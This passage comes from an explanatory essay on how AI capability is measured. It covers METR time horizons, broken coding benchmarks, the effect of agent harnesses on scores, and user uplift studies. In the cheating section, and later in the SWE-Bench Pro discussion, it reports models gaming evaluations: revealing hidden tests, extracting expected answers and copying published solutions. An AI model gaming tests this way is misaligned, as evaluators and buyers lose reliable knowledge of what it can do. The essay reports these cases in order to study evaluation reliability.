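where h is the system's 50% horizon (the formula gives one half when t equals h) and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fit consists in finding the h and β that best match the record of passes and failures.

The formula belongs to the same family as the Rasch model, but METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes people rather than on other systems' failures. A system's horizon therefore depends on the people METR timed, not on which other systems took the test. Dependence on the other systems tested was one of Voudouris and colleagues' complaints about item response theory.

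### Five hours or half an hour?

METR (2026), a January note on the method's limits by one of its main authors, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) on the original tasks. METR put the same model's 80% horizon at 27 minutes. These two points determine the whole curve. Between 27 and 289 minutes, task length grows by a factor of 10.7, or 3.42 doublings, and the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1. The natural logarithm of the odds therefore falls by 1.386, or about 0.41 per doubling, which means the odds shrink by about a third each time a task gets twice as long.

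An eight-hour task is 0.73 doublings longer than 289 minutes, so Opus 4.5's predicted chance of completing it, based on the curve, is 43%. For a two-minute task, which is 7.2 doublings shorter than 289 minutes, the predicted chance is 95%. For a 52-hour task, it is still 20%, although METR had no task that long.

"Five hours" and "half an hour" are thus two readings from one curve, and people who quote different ones don't disagree about Opus 4.5. Which reading is useful depends on how much harm a failure would do. If a programmer will check every repair to the online shop anyway, a system that succeeds half the time may save work. If repairs go live unchecked, an 80% success rate is far too low. According to the January note, some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and METR can't measure horizons at such rates. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly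 varied tasks at each length. If even 2% of those tasks were faulty, every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

A 50% success rate can combine tasks that a model always completes with tasks that it always fails. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's results page, gives a breakdown for GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The shop's owner has only one fault to repair, and a system with a suitable horizon may repair it every time or never.

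The two horizons also depend on each other, because METR reads both from a curve with only two adjustable numbers. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports the effect of altering Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered record was strictly better, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours. The 50% horizon fell because failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so that it reached 50% at a longer task length.

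If curves differ in steepness, they can cross. Imagine a rival to Opus 4.5 with a 50% horizon of 200 minutes whose log-odds fall by 0.8 per doubling of task length. Its 80% horizon would be an hour, so it would rank below Opus 4.5 at 50% and above it at 80%. But the March note gives some evidence that crossing may matter less in practice. It compared about a dozen ways of fitting the curves by how well each predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. The version that gave every model the same slope predicted best. Curves with the same slope never cross, so choosing 80% instead of 50% would change the number of hours but not the ranking. Real models' curves may be nearly parallel on these tasks, or METR may have too few tasks to measure the slopes.

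The pass mark also matters. When Kwa and colleagues instead gave partial credit on tasks scored on a sliding scale, the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from just under one hour to nearly two. They prefer the pass mark because averaging half the available points is easier than matching a human half the time.

### What to do about cheating

A system can also pass a test without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking and METR calls cheating. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, Sol's interim submissions contained code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR found more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

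METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. If METR counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. If it excludes them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is more than five years of full-time work. METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, but METR reports that this did not change its conclusions.

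The gap was smaller for an earlier model, GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), METR's first estimate was roughly 13 hours, which fell to about 6 hours without the successes that reviewers judged to be reward hacking.

Each way of counting cheating attempts suits a different question. The shop's owner wants a repaired checkout, so the owner would count them as failures. A company worried that an AI system might get past its automatic checks would count them as successes. Discarding them comes closest to Harding and Sharadin's method, in which an evaluator drops any output that was not directed at the task. They warned that success on the narrow set that remains is weak evidence. Sol is an extreme case because, without the cheating attempts, METR had no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

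METR can fix the bugs that Sol exploited, but it would still need a category for cheating, because someone has to decide which strategies a task forbids. METR thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats. Suppose a system stops the double discount by switching off all discount codes. The automatic check passes and no customer gets the discount twice. Whether this is a cheat, a poor repair or an acceptable stopgap depends on what the owner asked for.

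### How much do the modelling assumptions matter?

METR's March note also examines statistical choices. The fitting procedure mistakenly included a penalty on steep curves, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Other choices, such as the type of curve, are a matter of judgement. Reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, and some of them double the 80% horizon.

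The human times are noisy too. The note estimates that 80% of timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. METR has therefore probably overestimated the length of many of the tasks it lists as longest, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though the note stresses that the correction is uncertain.

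Leaving out the tasks that METR has published cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most models' horizons change by 10% or less. Seeing the published tasks in training could have raised the model's score on them, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the research tasks responsible for most of the difference. Those tasks reward making a program faster or more accurate, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at. The note's author suspects that the drop only reflects how much a handful of tasks can change the result.

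The largest source of uncertainty in the March note is the selection of tasks, which often accounts for a factor of two in either direction. Lee points out that the full interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR had about 230 tasks at that time, none longer than 30 hours. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay criticising the original study, counted only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 made their progress.

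### Which tasks, and whose hours?

In January 2026, METR replaced its original task suite with Time Horizon 1.1. It dropped 15 tasks, added 73 and revised 53 others, but kept the method. The announcement (METR, 2026) gives old and new estimates for the same models.

| Model | 50% horizon, old suite (minutes) | 50% horizon, new suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
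| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

The seven models rank in the same order in both columns, but the distances between them differ. GPT-5's horizon is 16 times as long as that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the old suite and 59 times as long on the new one. Most of the difference comes from the tasks and from random variation between runs, though METR also switched to new testing software. METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The two suites share most of their tasks, so an independent choice of software tasks might change the figures more.

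Outside software the differences are much larger. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a version of the group's method to other benchmarks, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. According to the January note on limits, horizons for mathematics were fairly close to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were bad at making out what was on the screen. In Baldwin's terms, skill at software was not very fungible. The gap between software and visual computer use is about as large as the gap in the table between the GPT-4 of November 2023 and Opus 4.5, released two years later.

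A model's time horizon on software tasks doesn't show how poor its vision is. An employer who wants a model to work through a screen needs to know this, even if each model has a single underlying ability that poor vision hides on some tasks.

Even a single task's length depends on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues took some real faults from one of METR's own programs and timed both the staff who maintained it and outside contractors as they fixed them. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One fault took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. The AI systems did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. If the shop's own programmer says that the discount fault is a five-minute job, the owner can't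 compare that estimate with a published horizon.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. Most had attended one of the world's top hundred universities, and they had about five years' experience on average. METR also had human times for only 5 of the new suite's 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Kwa and colleagues computed a horizon of about an hour and a half for the people, who could be paid for up to eight hours on a task. They think this figure is artificially low because the pay scheme rewarded giving up early. It still shows that "a human given eight hours" is not a natural unit of difficulty.

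METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because a computer has to be able to mark them. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear feedback, a limited resource or the need to coordinate in real time. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while they put writing a good research paper at 9 to 15. Among tasks of equal length, the success rate was about 8 percentage points lower for each extra point of messiness. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that every automatically marked test is biased towards clear-cut work in this way.

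METR addressed part of the problem in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents new tests of skills that matter for AI research. The new suite adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation doesn't always take an expert a week, so the length of the task is unlikely to explain why the models failed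 at it.

### Broken tasks

The tasks discussed so far worked as intended, but many tasks in widely used benchmarks are broken. In SWE-Bench Pro, a system must add a feature to an existing software project, and it succeeds if the result passes hidden tests for the feature without breaking anything else. On the 731 public tasks, the leading models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. After AI agents examined each one, a researcher judged 200 of them to be broken. Experienced engineers, with five reviewing each task, put the number at 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

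Some faults lower scores and others raise them. A good system can fail when the tests require details that the instructions never mention, or when the instructions leave out a requirement or point towards the wrong behaviour. An unfinished feature can pass when the tests check too little. If nothing could pass a broken task, the best possible score would be about 70%. Models reached 80.3%, so they must have passed some of the broken tasks. Adding 30% to a reported score, or subtracting it, would therefore not give the true score.

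The July audit withdraws OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, made only five months earlier in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had examined the 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. If no correct solution could pass those tests, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, and faulty tests, rather than limits in the models' ability, may explain that slow progress.

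Tests made up of mathematics problems with definite answers can also contain errors. The research organisation Epoch AI has had to correct some in FrontierMath, its collection of very hard problems.

### What a better test can fix

A test that rejects a correct repair is in error because the task frame determines the right mark. The penalty in METR's fitting procedure and a wrong answer in the key to a mathematics test are errors for the same reason. Careful checking removes such errors, and AI agents are making that checking cheaper. More money would also reduce sampling noise by paying for more tasks. With ten times as many long tasks, the interval for Opus 4.5, which ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes on the original suite, would be much narrower.

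Even with a perfect task suite of unlimited size, evaluators would still have to choose whether to require a 50% or 80% success rate, whether to measure task length by a contractor's or a maintainer's time, and what share of the tasks should be messy or involve a screen. If they chose differently, two evaluators who made no mistakes could report five hours and half an hour for the same system.

The distinction is not always clear. OpenAI's reviewers had to separate incomplete instructions from ordinary vagueness, which a competent programmer resolves by reading the surrounding code. Human engineers flagged 9.4% of the benchmark for tests that check too little, while the agents and their supervising researcher flagged 4.1%. Some of that difference may come from missed flaws, but some probably comes from disagreement about how thorough a repair has to be, which is a question about the frame.

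Capability can also be measured in money instead of hours. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which spending on a person and spending on an AI system would produce the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress, although its time horizon on METR's software tasks is more than three hours.

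The choice of tasks and the rule for success affect estimated rates of progress less than estimated levels of capability. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizon but doubled about as fast, every 204 days compared with 207. Success rates on messier and tidier tasks also rose at similar speeds. Changing the task suite had more effect, reducing the estimated doubling time from 165 to 131 days for models released from 2023 onwards. Judging whether AI systems are getting better at software therefore requires less detail about the tasks and conditions than judging whether one of them can repair the checkout.

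## How much does the software around the model change its score?

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) notes that METR's researchers spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning the harness for two of the models in their original time-horizon study, and less on the others. The researchers treat the published horizons as reasonable lower bounds, because a better harness might have raised them. Some of the measured difference between two models may therefore come from how much work went into their harnesses.

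Researchers measure this effect by keeping the model and the tasks fixed and swapping the harness. The score changes by 30 points or more in some experiments and by less than two in others.

### What the harness controls

A model working on the online shop's discount fault may exchange text with its harness dozens of times. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists the choices someone must make about these exchanges.

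One choice in designing a harness is what text to give the model. The harness assembles each input from the task description, standing instructions, the list of tools and the record of what has happened so far. The record keeps growing, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text. One of the harnesses that Zhang, Xu and colleagues built keeps the full record in order, up to about 200,000 tokens. Another allows 32,000 tokens, summarises the older steps and looks up the five that seem most relevant to the current one.

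Harnesses also differ in their tools. Mini-swe-agent, a popular minimal harness for programming, gives the model a single tool for typing commands and stops any command after 30 seconds. If the shop's automatic checks take a minute, the model has to run them in the background. Other harnesses have no such limit and provide separate tools for reading, searching and editing files.

The harness also determines what happens when something goes wrong. τ-bench, a test of customer service, comes with four harnesses. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) found in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* that one ends the attempt if the model makes a formatting mistake in a tool request, while another tolerates the same mistake. Finally, the harness determines when the work stops. It may end the work after 50 steps or when the model signals that it is finished, and it may first check the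 work and have the model correct any mistakes.

Ordinary code in the harness can even do the task itself. In ComtradeBench, which Zhang, Motaali and colleagues also maintain, a system has to download trade records from an unreliable service, remove the duplicates and submit a clean table. The original harness retried failed downloads, removed duplicates and submitted the table without the model's help. Two leading models each scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. In a later trial with the same harness, seven models submitted identical tables. The researchers then left all these steps to the models and compared the tables with the true records. On a task with many duplicates, four of the seven models still got full marks, GPT-4o averaged 0.4 out of 1, and the other two scored zero. The original score of 97.5 was accurate for each system but could not be used to choose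 between the models.

### Astra's memory

Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ because the two harnesses let the model remember different things. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that outsiders cannot read, and compacts long conversations so that the model can build on its earlier work.

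The run that scored 99.9% cost less than the run that scored 62.7%, at $19,000 compared with $26,000, according to ARC Prize. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Where both harnesses led to a solution, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. This suggests that the model spent much of its effort in the Standard harness repeating reasoning it had already done.

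OpenAI's rerun of the games with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already suggested the same thing. Sol's scores tripled when OpenAI's researchers retained its reasoning and turned on compaction. It completed all six levels of one game in OpenAI's harness, while no leading model had got past the first level in the official one. OpenAI chose that game for a video, so it probably isn't typical.

After Astra's release, many people compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW admits that its own coverage did the same, without mentioning that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. In that harness, Astra scores 55 points higher than Sol, and switching Astra to the adapter adds another 37. Replacing the model therefore made more difference than replacing the harness, but the harness would have made more difference if the two models had been more similar.

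ARC Prize still reports both kinds of result, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains how the harnesses differ.

### Five models on GAIA

The Astra result comes from one model on one unusual test. Starace, an independent researcher, ran a broader experiment and registered his predictions beforehand. He used GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants whose questions may require browsing the web, reading files or reasoning in several steps. Five models attempted the 139 public questions from its two easier levels, three times in each of three harnesses. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished.

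In the ReAct harness, the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool until it has an answer. In the planner-actor-rater harness, one model divides up the task, carries out the parts, and reviews the progress. In the third harness, the model writes a complete plan without using any tools, then starts afresh with that plan as input.

The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each model's scores with its best and worst harnesses. The last column counts crashed runs as wrong answers. The other two columns leave out runs that crashed because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models.

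| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2, crashes counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The 28 points are the difference between 84% for Opus with planner-actor-rater and 56% with ReAct.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. Anthropic's three models fit that prediction on level 1, where the gap shrinks from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus. On level 2, however, Opus, the strongest of the three, has the largest gap. Starace leaves the explanation open. Level 1 may be easy enough for Opus to do well in any harness (it got 83% right with ReAct), so a better harness has little to add. If so, stronger models still depend on the harness, but on harder tasks.

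A harness that helps one company's models may do little for another's. On level 2, the three Anthropic models scored 19 to 28 points higher with planner-actor-rater than with ReAct. Gemini scored 6 points higher and GPT-5.5 scored 2 points higher, and chance could explain both differences. The choice of harness therefore affects the comparison even when an evaluator uses the same one for every model, as ARC Prize does with its Standard harness. Anthropic's models would look worse relative to the other two if all five ran in ReAct than if all five ran in planner-actor-rater.

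Opus's 28-point gap depends on how crashes are counted, and it falls to 14 if they count as wrong answers. The connection fault mostly affected the two harnesses with a planning stage. When Starace included only questions that every combination had finished at least once, the results stayed close to the smaller figures. A crash doesn't show whether the model could have answered, which is a reason to leave crashes out. But questions that send the model to many web pages may be both harder and more likely to trigger the fault, so leaving crashes out could inflate the scores of the harnesses that crashed.

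ReAct also had different tools from the two planning harnesses. It had a browser that stays open between steps, while they had a search tool and a text editor. Planning may therefore not be what helped Opus, though harnesses could still matter, since tools are part of the harness. The two planning harnesses had the same tools, and Opus beat its ReAct score by nearly the same amount with each. Haiku's scores with the two differed a lot. It got only 22.6% of level 1 right with a plan written in advance, well below its score with planner-actor-rater.

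Starace switched off the models' reasoning mode to save money, although he had registered a plan to keep it on. A model that already reasons at length before acting might gain less from a harness that makes it plan.

### Hardly any difference in coding

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found much smaller effects on software engineering tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They started with the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI stopped recommending, and repaired or removed 480 of them. They then ran three models on the 642 tasks that were left. The three harnesses were mini-swe-agent, which has a single tool, and Pi and OpenCode, which have tools for reading, searching and editing. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

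| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The choice of harness hardly changed the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but Inkling's score differed by 7.5 points between Pi and OpenCode. The harness had more effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, a difference that a buyer who looked only at the score would miss. GLM-5.3 used about the same number in every harness.

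The differences are small partly because a model that solves 96% of the tasks in one harness can gain at most four points in another. On the 51 tasks that Dan and colleagues classed as hard, Inkling solved 21 (41%) in Pi and 32 (63%) in OpenCode. The two stronger models still varied little on these tasks, with Kimi K3 solving between 41 and 45 and GLM-5.3 solving 43 or 44.

The kind of task may matter too. A model that is programming can reread its edits in the project's files, so it loses less information when the harness drops part of the conversation than it would in ARC-AGI-3, where most of what it has learned is in its reasoning. None of these experiments tested this explanation.

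Dan and colleagues also scored each run 1 if it solved the task and 0 if it failed, then calculated how much of the variance in these scores each factor explains. The task accounts for 31.7% of the variance, the model for 2.65%, and the harness for 0.29%. Another 0.36% comes from particular models doing better in particular harnesses, and the remaining 65% is variation between runs that none of these factors explains.

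A harness can make a large difference to the success rate and still account for a small share of the variance, so the 0.29% doesn't show that the harness can be ignored. Suppose that one harness succeeds in 80% of attempts and another in 60%, with equally many attempts in each. The overall success rate is 70%, and the variance of a single result is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Each harness is 0.1 away from the average, so the harness accounts for 0.1² = 0.01 of that variance. This is less than 5% of the total, although most buyers would care about a 20-point difference.

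In the data from Dan and colleagues, the harness's 0.29% share corresponds to averages of 95.2% for OpenCode, 94.3% for mini-swe-agent and 92.2% for Pi. The model's 2.65% share corresponds to averages of 97.1% for Kimi K3, 96.2% for GLM-5.3 and 88.5% for Inkling. The model's share is nine times the harness's mainly because Inkling is included. Without Inkling, the models' averages would differ by less than a point, and so would the harnesses' averages.

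### How much of it is luck?

The same system can get different scores when it is run twice on the same tasks. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues tested three models in all four of τ-bench's harnesses, on 15 customer service tasks for an online shop. GPT-4o solved 67% of the tasks in one harness and 40% in another, but none of the three models had a statistically significant difference between its best and worst harness. GPT-4o's 27-point gap looks similar to the ones in Starace's study, but it amounts to only four tasks.

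The researchers then reran one combination, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the harness where it had solved 11 tasks, on the same tasks with the same settings. This time it solved 13, which raised its score from 73% to 87%.

Comparing the best of several harnesses with the worst makes the problem more serious, because luck alone will produce some gap. The rerun suggests that a score on these 15 tasks has a random error of roughly 12 points. With errors of that size, the best and worst of four equally good harnesses would differ by about 24 points on average, which is nearly as large as the gap for GPT-4o. This estimate is uncertain because it relies on a single rerun. ReAct was the worst harness for all three models, which is some evidence that the harness does matter. If it made no difference, the same harness would come last for all three models about one time in sixteen.

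The same caution applies to the small gaps in Starace's table. GPT-5.5's differences of 4 and 6 points could not have come out negative, so their being above zero is only weak evidence that the software matters. Luck can't easily explain the larger gaps. With the crashes left out, the range of plausible scores for Opus and Sonnet on level 2 with ReAct does not overlap with the ranges for the other two harnesses.

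The software used to run and grade the tasks also causes errors. The original software for grading SWE-Bench Pro sometimes started as many as 128 processes to check a small file and then crashed. On other tasks it ran out of memory or time because it tested the whole project instead of the relevant part. In the comparison of harnesses, Dan and colleagues found that 13 of 5,778 attempts failed because Pi and OpenCode gave the model a different version of a supporting program from the one the grader used. The effect was tiny, but someone who saw only the scores would have attributed these failures to the model.

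Time limits also make scores depend on the speed of the service. Each system had 50 minutes per task. Gemini 3.8 Flash hit the limit on 78 of the 642 tasks, although its unfinished work passed on 65 of those. The other 13 are 2% of the benchmark, which is more than the gap between some neighbouring systems' scores, so a faster server might have moved Gemini up a place or two.

Access to the internet had a much larger effect than any of these faults. While repairing the benchmark, the researchers found that a leading model had copied published solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked the site, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. They count the copying as an exploit because the benchmark should test whether a system can write the repair, but the shop's owner might be happy with a repair that the system found online.

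### Does the harness matter more than the model?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that when leading models of similar ability are tested on long tasks, scores vary at least as much with the harness (the software around the model) as with the model, and often more. They conclude that nobody should use benchmark scores to compare models without knowing which harness was used.

The paper's main evidence is an experiment with three models, three harnesses and 100 programming tasks, each run twice. The first harness keeps the whole conversation and never retries a failed tool. The second summarises the conversation, retries failed tools and explains errors to the model. The third adds checks after every step and can return to an earlier state when something goes wrong.

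| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

A better harness raised every model's score by 8.5 to 13 points. Within a single harness, the models' scores differed by at most five points. On average, the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. Dan and colleagues, by contrast, found that the variance between models was about nine times the variance between harnesses.

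The two results are compatible because each ratio depends on what the researchers chose to compare. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked three models that a public leaderboard had placed within one point of each other, and three harnesses that ranged from minimal to elaborate. If they had added a fourth model that scored 20 points below GPT-5.4 in every harness, the variance between models would have been about four times the variance between harnesses. If they had instead dropped the minimal harness, the ratio of harness variance to model variance would have fallen from 7.8 to about 3.3.

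Comparing only similar models is reasonable, since buyers usually choose between models that look roughly equal. But it largely guarantees the result, because differences between models selected for having similar scores cannot explain much of the variation, whatever the harnesses are like. The paper concedes that nobody has a good test of which models are comparable, and that the leaderboard it used to judge this also depends on harnesses.

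The models' order also changed with the harness. GPT-5.4 came first in the minimal harness, Kimi K2.6 in the improved one and GLM-5.1 in the full one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues count six reversals in nine comparisons. Two of the leads behind that count are only half a point, or one success in 200 attempts. If both had gone the other way, there would have been four reversals. The two runs of each model and harness never differed by more than a point, but another sample of 100 tasks could easily have produced a different order.

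The paper also collects results published by others. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-Bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a harness built for programming and 34% in a general-purpose one. These examples show that large differences occur but not how common they are, because people are more likely to write about a harness that changed a score than about one that didn't.

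Zhang, Xu and colleagues make a theoretical argument that a system's ability to recover from errors is a property of the harness and will not improve with a better model. They reason that a model receives only the information the harness gives it, including any record of earlier steps. The ComtradeBench results count against this argument. GPT-4o began every attempt at the duplicates task by requesting page 0, although the pages started at 1. In 14 of 30 attempts, it tried page 1 after a few rejections and then solved the task. In the other 16, it repeated the same request until it gave up. The harness was the same in all 30 attempts, so whether GPT-4o recovered depended on what the model did after the error.

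The argument shows that a bad enough harness can ruin any model's score, but not that the harnesses people use differ enough to affect scores more than the choice of model does. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did about as well with one tool as with many, presumably because all three harnesses gave them what they needed.

### Do different harnesses put the models in the same order?

A harness that raises every model's score by ten points does not change their ranking. A buyer choosing between models mainly needs to know whether another harness would change the ranking. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated this for nine benchmarks, using 29,923 attempts by 54 models in 13 harnesses from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection.

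Their measure works like the agreement between two examiners who mark the same candidates. For a benchmark with n tasks, it is

(M + T/n) / (M + T/n + H + E/n).

M is the variance from differences between models that persist across tasks and harnesses. T is the variance from some models being better at particular tasks, H is the variance from some models doing better in particular harnesses, and E is the remaining variance. As the number of tasks grows, the measure approaches M / (M + H), which is 0.8 if M is four times H and 0.2 if M is a quarter of H.

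The estimates run from 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, to 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, one of the scientific benchmarks. This partly reconciles the experiments, since different harnesses produce much the same ranking on some benchmarks, while on others the ranking depends largely on the harness. The estimates are rough, because most of these benchmarks had only two harnesses and many models ran in only one of them. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from almost zero to 0.58, but the interval for CORE-Bench Hard starts at 0.63, so the difference between the two is probably real.

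When Hardy and colleagues combined all nine benchmarks, the data favoured neither the model nor the harness as having the larger overall effect. However, they estimated an 84% probability that the harness matters more than the model in determining which tasks a system solves. A system can therefore get the same score with two harnesses while solving different tasks with each.

Running the same models in more harnesses would make their ranking more reliable, but adding tasks would barely help. On Online-Mind2Web, the reliability of the ranking is 0.148, and it would rise only to 0.153 with an unlimited number of similar tasks. The gain would be at most about 0.1 on any of the nine benchmarks.

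If we instead rank systems, each a particular model in a particular harness, the reliability is at least 0.93 on every benchmark. The same data are enough to judge with confidence which of these systems is best at using websites, but they provide almost no information about which of these models is best.

Results on CORE-Bench Hard give some support to the view that a capability belongs to the model alone. M, the difference between models that stays the same when the harness changes, is close to a measure of such a capability, and it is large on that benchmark. On Online-Mind2Web, M is small compared with H, so there is little harness-independent ability for a score to measure. M is also an average over harnesses like the ones in the data, so a new way of preserving a model's memory, such as the one that raised Astra's score, could change M without any change to the models.

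## Do test results carry over to real users and workplaces?

The experiments on harnesses left out ordinary users. A researcher set the task and, in most cases, a program marked the model's result. Outside a test, somebody has to describe the problem to the system, judge the answer and act on it, so what people achieve with a model depends partly on their own skill. Researchers measure how much a model helps people as uplift, which is how much better they do a task with an AI system than without it. A benchmark score can't measure uplift, because the test includes neither users nor a comparison group working without AI.

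### Patients and chatbots

Bean and colleagues (2025) made the comparison directly in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios and asked what condition might explain the symptoms and what the patient should do next. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, any source of information they liked.

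When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The gap was smaller for deciding what to do next, where the models alone were right in 56.3% of cases and people using them in fewer than 44.2%.

Users often left out details that were in the scenario, and when a model did mention a correct condition, they often failed to include it in their final answer. The score of 94.9% is accurate for a user who enters the complete case and recognises the right answer among several suggestions. A hospital deciding whether to offer patients a chatbot needs an estimate that accounts for the patients' skill. Saying that the models had the capability but the public lacked the skill to use it would repeat the excuse that Baldwin objected to.

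Leaving out details can lower a model's score even when no patient takes part. According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Zada and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4.0 incomplete, open-ended questions like those people ask when diagnosing themselves. Expert and non-expert judges both accepted only 31% of the 94 answers. The two groups agreed with each other only 34% of the time, so the low figure may partly reflect disagreement about what counts as correct.

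A doctor would ask for the missing details. *MentalHospital* (2026) tests this skill in simulated psychiatric interviews, where the model has to draw information out of the patient. It compared 12 models with 14 medical trainees and 8 experienced clinicians. Across five objective measures, the trainees scored an average of 27 percentage points higher than the strongest model built for medicine. In subjective ratings, the best models beat the clinicians on diagnostic rigour and suitability of treatment but did worse at interviewing. A chatbot might therefore help patients more if it asked better questions, even if its medical knowledge stayed the same.

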